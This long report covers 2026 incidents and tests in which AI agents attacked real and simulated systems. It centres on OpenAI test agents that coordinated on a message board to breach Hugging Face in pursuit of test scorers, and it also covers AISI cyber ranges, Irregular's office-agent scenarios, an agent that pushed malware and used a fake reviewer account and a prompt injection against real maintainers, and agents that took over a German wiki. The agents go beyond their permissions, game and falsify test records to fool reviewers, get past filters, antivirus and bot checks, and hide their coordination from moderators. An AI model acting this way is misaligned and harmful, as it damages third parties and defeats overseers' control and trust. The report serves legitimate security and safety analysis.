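The news spread quickly on the board. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active there for several hours joined the attack, and about 700 agents joined in all. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers. The agents controlled the workers by placing commands in a public Hugging Face dataset, which the workers checked every five seconds. The workers returned their results through the same dataset, so they never had to contact the agents directly.

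### Under 13 hours from one worker to several clusters

The agents had administrative access to several of Hugging Face's clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a single worker. How far each agent got depended largely on which credential it found.

One GPT-5.6 agent took a temporary credential that belonged to the machine running its worker. Because the credential followed least privilege, the agent could read details of that machine, but Hugging Face's permission checks refused its wider requests. Other agents got through because the credentials they used had excessive permissions. One of them, on another worker, found a credential that could read the key to Hugging Face's tool for managing access to clusters. With that key it listed about 54 destinations and could inspect a cluster as an administrator would. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the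 intrusion* also mentions one shared credential with full administrator rights.

OpenAI describes the access to that cluster as read-only. In another connected cluster, agents started a program with access to the whole machine it ran on, so they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as read them.

Over the next day and a half, the agents collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and the company's messaging service. As an extra protection, Hugging Face had made its code reachable only from its private network. The agents got past this by using a stolen key to enrol the Modal customer's container in that network. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also got Hugging Face's automated build system to run their code by proposing a change to one repository under a misleading description. The change never became part of a release.

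Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but many had already stopped for another reason. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack that weekend if they had kept running.

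### What the agents took and what they left alone

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. A person who failed thousands of times might give up or run out of time, but the agents could quickly replace one failed approach with another.

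Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with the hacking tests. They also read operational records tied to search queries. OpenAI says agents copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face, in one case after encrypting it. People outside the two companies could therefore have seen some of it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users run on its site. The company also checked its published packages and found them clean. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

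The agents also did not cause an outage at Hugging Face, although they could have. One found a key that could delete or reboot running machines, but decided that using it would be too great an ethical risk. It kept using other stolen credentials. According to Fortune, whenever an agent sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud provider, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face's machines kept running partly because the agents held back, so an attacker who wanted an outage could have caused one with the same access.

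### Why OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. It had already reported the attack to the police (the FBI, according to The Decoder). The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet suspect that its own tests were the source.

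OpenAI found out because of a different break-in. On 19 July, agents in new test runs again gained administrator access to the package server, some of them using a stolen key and other tools that earlier agents had left there. Agents then took control of one of OpenAI's clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later.

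On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to an attack. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack, and it told the public on 21 July.

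Each company had lacked evidence that the other held. The attack reached Hugging Face from a Modal customer's container and through ordinary public web services, not directly from OpenAI. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, in which they openly discussed the attack, but it monitored such reasoning mainly when its staff used models for coding, and less in research tests. No agent told anyone at OpenAI about the attack, and only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents even considered doing so, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

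OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier warning would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test. The June alert reached people who understood much of what the agents were doing, and the run still continued.

Schneier on Security asks why the US authorities are not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The blog compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and led to its author's conviction. But Robert Morris released the worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained, so a prosecutor would have to show more than that the agents broke in.

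### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tests. Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive, though on either account the agents were trying to get a better score. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in learning about or accessing the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to classify the reasoning. They had far too much material to read themselves and did not have time to check the model's classifications in detail.

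Much of the pressure came from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely as any other to come up there. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, however. By ExploitGym's estimate, 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw, which would be more than the 198 unsolved tasks. Perhaps the estimate is too high, or perhaps models got some of the flags by other means.

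An impossible task explains why an agent would look for a way around the rules, but the agent could also report that the task was impossible and stop. OpenAI attributes the choice to get around the rules partly to training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and also succeeded.

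OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and suspects that they carried the habit over to settings where they did not have the tool. This explanation fits the events of May, which began in training and did not involve hacking tasks. But only OpenAI has examined the training data, and how the behaviour arose was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

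The message board also led agents to join the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One quoted by Axios reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others wanted to help the group even when they would gain nothing themselves. But at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, and ethical objections on the board stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Many of the agents on the board had been looking for a way to cheat before they found it, so the high rate of participation does not show that most of OpenAI's agents would have joined.

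The research model supplied most of the attackers, but OpenAI has not published how many copies of each model it ran, so it is also hard to say how much worse the research model was than GPT-5.6 Sol. The commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could take part too, at least with reduced safeguards, since GPT-5.6 agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker and copied private data.

### Would the safeguards in OpenAI's products have prevented it?

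OpenAI argues that three safeguards in its commercial products, which it left out of these tests, would have detected this behaviour or made it much rarer.

Filters normally look for dangerous hacking and block it. OpenAI reports that these filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think filters would probably also have blocked many of the actions in the attack, although they did not test this. But ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so filters that flag it may be responding only to the assignment. The first signs of trouble came in tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database. A filter would have had no reason to block either task, so it would have had to recognise the later actions as dangerous.

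OpenAI's coding product also gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with these instructions and the product's usual software around the model. Agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its former level, which suggests that the same models behave very differently in ordinary use. This reduction may still not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. One agent found both the leaked credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others then built on its work. With seven attackers instead of 700, the attack would probably have been slower and smaller, but the agent that found the way in could still have been among them.

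The remaining safeguard is a second model that reviews risky commands before they run. OpenAI tested it on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. However, the reviewer can judge only the commands it is shown, and the agents had been learning to falsify the record by appearing to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records they studied. These were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer, and the agents' preparations for them were visible. A reviewer that caught those preparations could have stopped the agents before the trick worked.

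OpenAI sells the products it is defending here, and nobody outside the company has checked these results, because its agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The results support the claim that an attack like this is much less likely to start from an ordinary customer's account, but they do not establish that the safeguards would have prevented this attack. The safeguards also do not protect the tests themselves, because OpenAI switches off its filters to measure what a model can do. Safety during those tests depends on the sandbox, the network controls and the people who answer the alerts.

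## Attackers' use of agents, and tests of what agents can take over

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but in other cases people have deliberately used agents to break into real organisations. Researchers have also released agents into simulated networks to measure how much the agents can take over. Investigators of real attacks have to reconstruct them from traces, and often can't tell whether a person or an agent took a particular step. Researchers can see every step of a test, but the simulated networks are usually smaller than a real company's and have nobody defending them.

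### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), some attempts succeeded.

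Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with crimes, so the attackers posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Honest testers also break into networks, with the owner's permission, and many of their individual tasks look the same as an attacker's.

People chose the targets and built the software that ran Claude. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation independently, by Anthropic's estimate. It scouted the networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it found. People stepped in at a few points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, or to decide which data to take.

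Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the percentage, which measures the amount of work. A person may need only ten minutes to choose a target and approve a break-in, but the attack can't proceed without those decisions. Claude also sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

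Some outside security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that defenders can use to look for the same attacker in their own systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic also sells the model whose abilities it was describing. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that agents can do this kind of work, which makes the 2025 account more plausible. But those agents used much newer models, so the break-in can't confirm how much the older model did by itself.

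Anthropic banned the accounts involved and added ways to flag similar attacks. It could do so only because the attackers' model ran on its servers. If they had downloaded an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, no provider would have been monitoring their use and there would have been no account to ban.

### From a public web tool to a private database

On 10 May 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion that reached a private database in a little over an hour. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes it as the first intrusion Sysdig's researchers had captured that was driven by an AI agent.

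The attacker got in through marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a web browser. The victim's copy was open to the internet and had a known flaw that gave outsiders control of the machine. The attacker found two cloud credentials there and used them to get into the part of the victim's AWS account that stores secrets. One of those secrets was the key to a bastion, a gateway machine to an internal network. From the bastion, the attacker copied a whole internal database in less than two minutes.

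The victim had control over most of what went wrong. A newer version of marimo fixes the flaw, and the owner could have kept the program off the open internet. The credentials didn't need to be on an exposed machine, and a program for analysing data rarely needs permission to read the key to a gateway. Detecting the attack was harder, because the attacker spread 12 requests over 11 network addresses in 22 seconds. An alarm that looks for many requests from one address would have missed them. Nothing in Clark's account suggests a failure in AWS itself.

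Clark attributes only the phase after the break-in to an agent. It isn't known who chose the target, or whether a person broke into marimo. After the attacker left the marimo machine, 48 minutes passed before anyone used the stolen cloud credentials. A person could have spent that time looking through what the first stage had found and deciding to continue. (This pause is also why the attack took about 69 minutes by Sysdig's own timeline, although Clark's summary gives it as under an hour.)

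The style of the commands suggests that an agent was at work. One block began with a Chinese comment meaning "See what else we can do", which looks like a model's planning note that ended up among its commands. Many commands cut their output short, as one would for a model that can read only a limited amount at once, and put markers between results so that another program could separate them. The attacker also took a password from one command's output and used it in the next.

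Clark's argument about the database is weaker. Clark argues that the attacker asked for tables by name without any evidence that they existed, which suggests a model guessing from general knowledge. But the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the names there. Clark also concedes that a careful person might write a script that shows any one of the signs in the command style. An agent is still the most likely explanation for all of those signs together, though nobody has found the agent or its instructions.

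The speed is a problem for defenders, whoever was in control. A theft of cloud credentials that Google disclosed in September 2026 took less than six hours. At a company whose staff check security alerts only during working hours, either attack could have started and finished before anyone saw an alert.

Clark argues that agents have changed the cost of such attacks more than they have changed what attackers can do: "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." An agent adapts to each new target without needing a person to rewrite a script, so the attacker pays only for computing time. If this is right, small companies that were never worth an expert's time may become worth attacking.

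### How common such attacks have become

For most of 2026, the number of attacks showed little sign of this. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that direct AI models through an attack. Their makers intended them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find the gaps. The framework currently getting the most attention is Artex,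 which attackers reportedly used to compromise systems at the European Commission.

The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. It said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Attacks have changed in speed, scale, persistence and price. The agency attributes the low price largely to these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The Sysdig case fits the finding about weaknesses, since the attacker used a known flaw and some badly placed credentials.

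So the attacks seen so far were ones that ordinary precautions could have prevented. Tests of the strongest models give a less reassuring picture.

### The UK's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. The model must plan the attack, link many steps together and recover when one fails. Short hacking puzzles don't test these abilities, because a model can be good at each separate step and still lose track during a long attack.

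One range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company network in 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the earlier success rate. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had previously finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

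These ranges were easier than a real network. Their designers had deliberately left a way in. They had no security team or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, as AISI acknowledged. An agent that fails noisily a hundred times and succeeds once would do well on "The Last Ones", but in a well-defended company, one of those failures might get it thrown out before it reached the next step.

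### Zero Energy

AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices. The builders didn't plant a way in, so a model has to find weaknesses they didn't know about.

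AISI spent five months on the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Two of the first three models it tried solved it in every run they completed:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in the test equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which many headlines cited, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

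Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building their own tools, whereas earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. AISI had never seen the Astra models' approach in its ranges. The NCSC has observed that real attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses. A company that has fixed all of these is safe from an agent that can exploit only those, but perhaps not from one that can do original research.

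AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, and still monitors them. To use the tested capabilities against real companies, a criminal would have to get around the safeguards, steal the model or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but it doesn't assume that open-weight models will match more recent gains as quickly.

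Because of a setup error, the models also started further inside the network than AISI intended. They could reach internal systems, though they had no login credentials. The test therefore shows much more about how well they spread through a network than about how they would get into one. This is still useful because real attackers often get a first foothold easily, as in the marimo case. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

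The lack of a security team is a bigger limitation. Automated controls were running, but nobody was monitoring them and responding, so the test can't show whether the models could have stayed hidden or kept their access. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice something odd and disconnect a few machines. But people don't always act on what they notice. In June 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents scanning the company's internal network and let the test continue.

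Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave the true success rate uncertain. A model with a true rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. More importantly, all the runs were against the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but not what share of other hardened networks it could break into. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search.

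Cheating can distort such results too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. In a test with a planted route and a secret answer, a model that finds the answer some other way gets a score it hasn't earned. This is less of a worry for Zero Energy because it has no intended route, so an unexpected way in is a real success unless the model has attacked the test equipment.

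AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a different setup or a larger budget might bring out more ability. It also concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model qualifies for that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second criterion if a simulated company counts as a hardened target.

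The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A week earlier, it had said that attackers' agents were exploiting nothing new. Both statements can be true because the attackers were using cheap models with ready-made software, while AISI was testing the best models available with their safeguards off.

### Real products and cloud systems

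The other route to the "Critical" level, through zero-days in real systems, needs a different kind of test. Irregular, a company that studies the security risks of AI models, runs one called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

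GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult. It succeeded in every completed run against Zero Energy, a simulated company, but failed every Elite challenge, the category with the best-protected targets in Irregular's collection. Large cloud providers have more money and more specialists to protect their core systems than almost anyone else, so those systems may be closer to the Elite category than to Zero Energy.

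Irregular also ran shorter exercises, including some on evading detection, which AISI's ranges don't measure. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. Solving an exercise at least once is a generous standard for an attacker who must stay hidden, because one failed attempt may alert the defender.

Neither Zero Energy nor "The Last Ones" tests an attack on a cloud. Zero Energy has no cloud systems, and therefore no control plane for an agent to capture. In *Can AI Attack the Cloud?*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a system of several AI agents it built to attack cloud environments autonomously. The experiment supports the view that agents can transfer these skills to cloud systems. But Unit 42 attacked a cloud built for the experiment, and Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in showing that clouds need more security because it sells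 cloud security products.

Defenders can use the same skills. In July 2026, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. An owner can run such a search first and with full access, while an intruder has to discover the system from outside. The owner then has to fix what the models find.

### Agents that attacked without being told to

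In all of these tests, people told the agents to attack. Irregular also examined whether agents doing ordinary office work might attack the systems around them. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a simulated company, MegaCorp, where agents built on standard commercial models did routine jobs. Their instructions did not mention security or hacking.

In one scenario, a lead agent had to find a document on the company's internal wiki and passed the job to a second agent. When the second agent reported that the wiki had refused it access, the lead agent kept pressing it to find another way. The second agent then studied the wiki's source code and found a secret key that a programmer had left in it. It used the key to forge an administrator's login, which let it bypass the access rule and fetch the document.

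Another agent looked after a backup server and received a request to download a malicious file, which the server's antivirus software blocked. The agent tried to switch the antivirus off but didn't have permission. It then searched the machine, found an administrator's password in a maintenance script, and used it to disable the antivirus and complete the download. Least privilege initially stopped the agent, but failed because someone had stored a more powerful credential where the agent could read it.

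In the last scenario, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A user asked for a post that included passwords from an internal document. A filter that scans outgoing text blocked the post, and the reviewing agent also objected. The writing agent argued that management had already approved the content and that a delay would cost the company money, and the reviewer gave in. Together they disguised the passwords in the post so that the filter didn't recognise them.

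Irregular overstates its results when it says that no one asked the agents for any of this. In the last scenario, a malicious user asked for the passwords, although the agents chose how to get them past the filter. The wiki scenario is better evidence, since the request was innocent and the pressure came entirely from another agent. Even there, Irregular encouraged the agents to persist. It used the kind of instructions that developers often give to help agents finish more work, such as that a task is urgent or that the agent should analyse an error and find a way to proceed. Irregular thinks these instructions contributed to the attacks.

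Irregular reports that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but gives no number, so it is unclear whether a company with a thousand agents should expect this every hour or once a year. Similar cases have occurred outside the laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server met a login barrier, found another way to get full control of the machine, and used it without asking for permission. Another model took login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

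Newer models do not necessarily behave better. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, the shared components that other programs depend on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also had an incident in which agents in a cyber test acted against real people and organisations.

The exposed password in MegaCorp's maintenance script would have been as useful to an outside intruder as to the backup agent. But the company's own agent already has a valid account inside its systems, and its activity looks normal until it starts searching for a way around an obstacle.

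### What this predicts for defended commercial clouds

None of these attackers or testers targeted a large commercial cloud while its security team was defending it, so any prediction must be inferred from easier targets. The risk looks greatest in the part of the cloud that customers secure themselves. The Sysdig case shows how quickly one credential can lead to the next. Customers who patch promptly, keep credentials off exposed machines and limit what each credential can do should be able to block most of the attacks investigators have described so far.

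This protection is likely to weaken as more attackers get models like those that solved Zero Energy, because the two newest models solved that network in every run even though it followed many good practices. A typical run cost $168, so an attacker could try a hundred such networks for about $17,000, not counting the work of getting initial access to each. Human defenders may make the decisive difference, but the tests haven't measured their effect.

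There is much less reason to expect an agent to take over a provider's own control plane. In the Hugging Face attack, Modal's isolation kept the agents inside one customer's container, and GPT-6 Astra's failure on the Elite challenges suggests that some targets are still too hard for it. But AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, so current failures are weak evidence of what next year's models will fail to do.

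None of these attackers set out to stop a service, either. The spies of 2025 wanted information, and the intruder in the Sysdig case copied a database and left. The tests measured how much access a model could gain, not how long it could keep a service down. The closest case to a deliberate shutdown was the coding agent that took over a machine in February, and stopping the web server was part of its assigned task.

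Attackers who wanted an outage could often cause one with the access they already had. The Sysdig intruder read the database with a password that seems to have belonged to the application using it, and applications can usually change and delete their own data. Deleting the data would probably have been no harder than copying it, and would have stopped one company's application until the company restored a backup. To bring down a region, an agent would need control over something that many customers share, and no published test has measured whether an agent can gain that control.

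## Agents that acted against particular people and websites

An agent can harm one person or website without reaching systems that many customers share. During 2026, agents pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code, filled an old German website with their own notes, tried to break into sites that publish statistics, and attacked another maintainer's character in a blog post. No one has shown that a person chose these targets, which raises the question of how the agents chose them.

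### A maintainer mistaken for part of a test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing one of its existing cyber ranges with a new one. In each of 122 attempts, spread across seven models, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

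By those figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The comparison is rough because the attempts influenced each other. One agent left messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed the instructions.

In the most serious case, the agent began by searching GitHub for words connected with its task, as shown in a diagram from AISI's technical paper that Willison (2026) reproduces. It found a real project and mistook it for part of the test. The two developers it targeted had no connection with the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

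The agent needed approval from the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code. It proposed a change that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden malware. It then created a second GitHub account and posed as an independent reviewer to vouch for the change. It emailed both maintainers under invented names and planted a prompt injection for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

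A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this, then waited a few minutes before posting a supporting comment from its second account so that the two would not look coordinated. It also replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accident. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

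It is unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If so, it was confused rather than malicious, but such confusion is also dangerous because anyone whose project happens to match a search term could become a target.

The test's design contributed to the misbehavior. In some attempts, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by leaving the intended scope. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge but still misbehaved. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

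The misbehaviour started on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran, so an agent that did not need Tor might have continued for longer.

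GitHub's restrictions therefore helped expose the agent, although they did not stop it from opening false accounts. After AISI reported the incident, the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users involved. Other services' sign-up checks also failed. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six network service providers and solved four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

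### The wiki that became a message board

OpenAI's agents had turned a package server inside the company into a message board in May 2026. Other OpenAI agents did the same to DSEWiki, a public German wiki for software developers that is about 25 years old. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade.

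These agents were answering research questions that required them to search the web. OpenAI let them read web pages but blocked most attempts to send anything. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the designers of this restriction probably assumed that a request to read a page cannot change the page, which is how the web is supposed to work. The wiki's software dates from the early 2000s and does not follow that rule, so the agents could edit pages while appearing only to read them.

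The agents' messages suggest that each task had a time limit, and that they were leaving answers for each other to save time. They began posting collections of links on 24 May. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June, but activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the following week, an average of more than one a minute.

The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June the agents noticed the pattern and began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice about the clean-up, telling others which backup to use if the page disappeared. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves over six weeks, and adds that some posts discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators.

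The activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Similar traffic through a different website collapsed on the same day, so the cause was probably a change at the source rather than the moderator's actions. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees started visiting the wiki after the activity stopped. However, the scheduled end of a training run would have looked much the same from outside.

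OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, but that alone is weak evidence of its involvement because anyone can rent a machine there. OpenAI did not announce the incident before outside researchers published their findings on 4 September. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one.

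Researchers soon found other sites that agents had used in the same way. Fortune (2026) put the number at twelve. According to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), the behaviour on the additional sites did not amount to hacking. It is less clear whether the behaviour on DSEWiki did, since the agents there worked against the moderator and discussed attacking the site.

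### Attempts on statistics websites

Some agents went on to try hacking while looking for ordinary facts. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to break into three sites in May and June 2026. The researchers, led by the non-profit lab Transluce, found the attempts in the public records of a security service that opens web addresses on request and reports what it finds. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they could not open directly.

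The agents targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library; the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), which publishes health statistics; and Data USA, a free service that turns US government data into charts. In each case, the agents first tried to get the data normally. When that failed, they sent a few requests designed to make a badly protected site run their input as commands. The tasks had nothing to do with security, and Data USA's figures are already public.

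*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's protection blocked two of the attempts on the AIHW. The agents then got past the bot filters on a server that developers use to test changes. Getting past a bot filter only lets an agent send requests, and Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three attempted break-ins succeeded. They could see only part of the traffic, so they do not rule out that one did.

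The AIHW case and the breach that the Australian government announced in September involved different websites, though Deutscher treats them as the same incident. The breach affected a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine on 18 June. It met repeated blocks, found a way around them, read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "aggregated medical statistics" and the impact as relatively minor.

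The agent may not have needed to hack the portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that the site directed visitors to a guest page that required no login. The files written to the server may have been chart images, which the portal had created automatically for years whenever someone requested a chart. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

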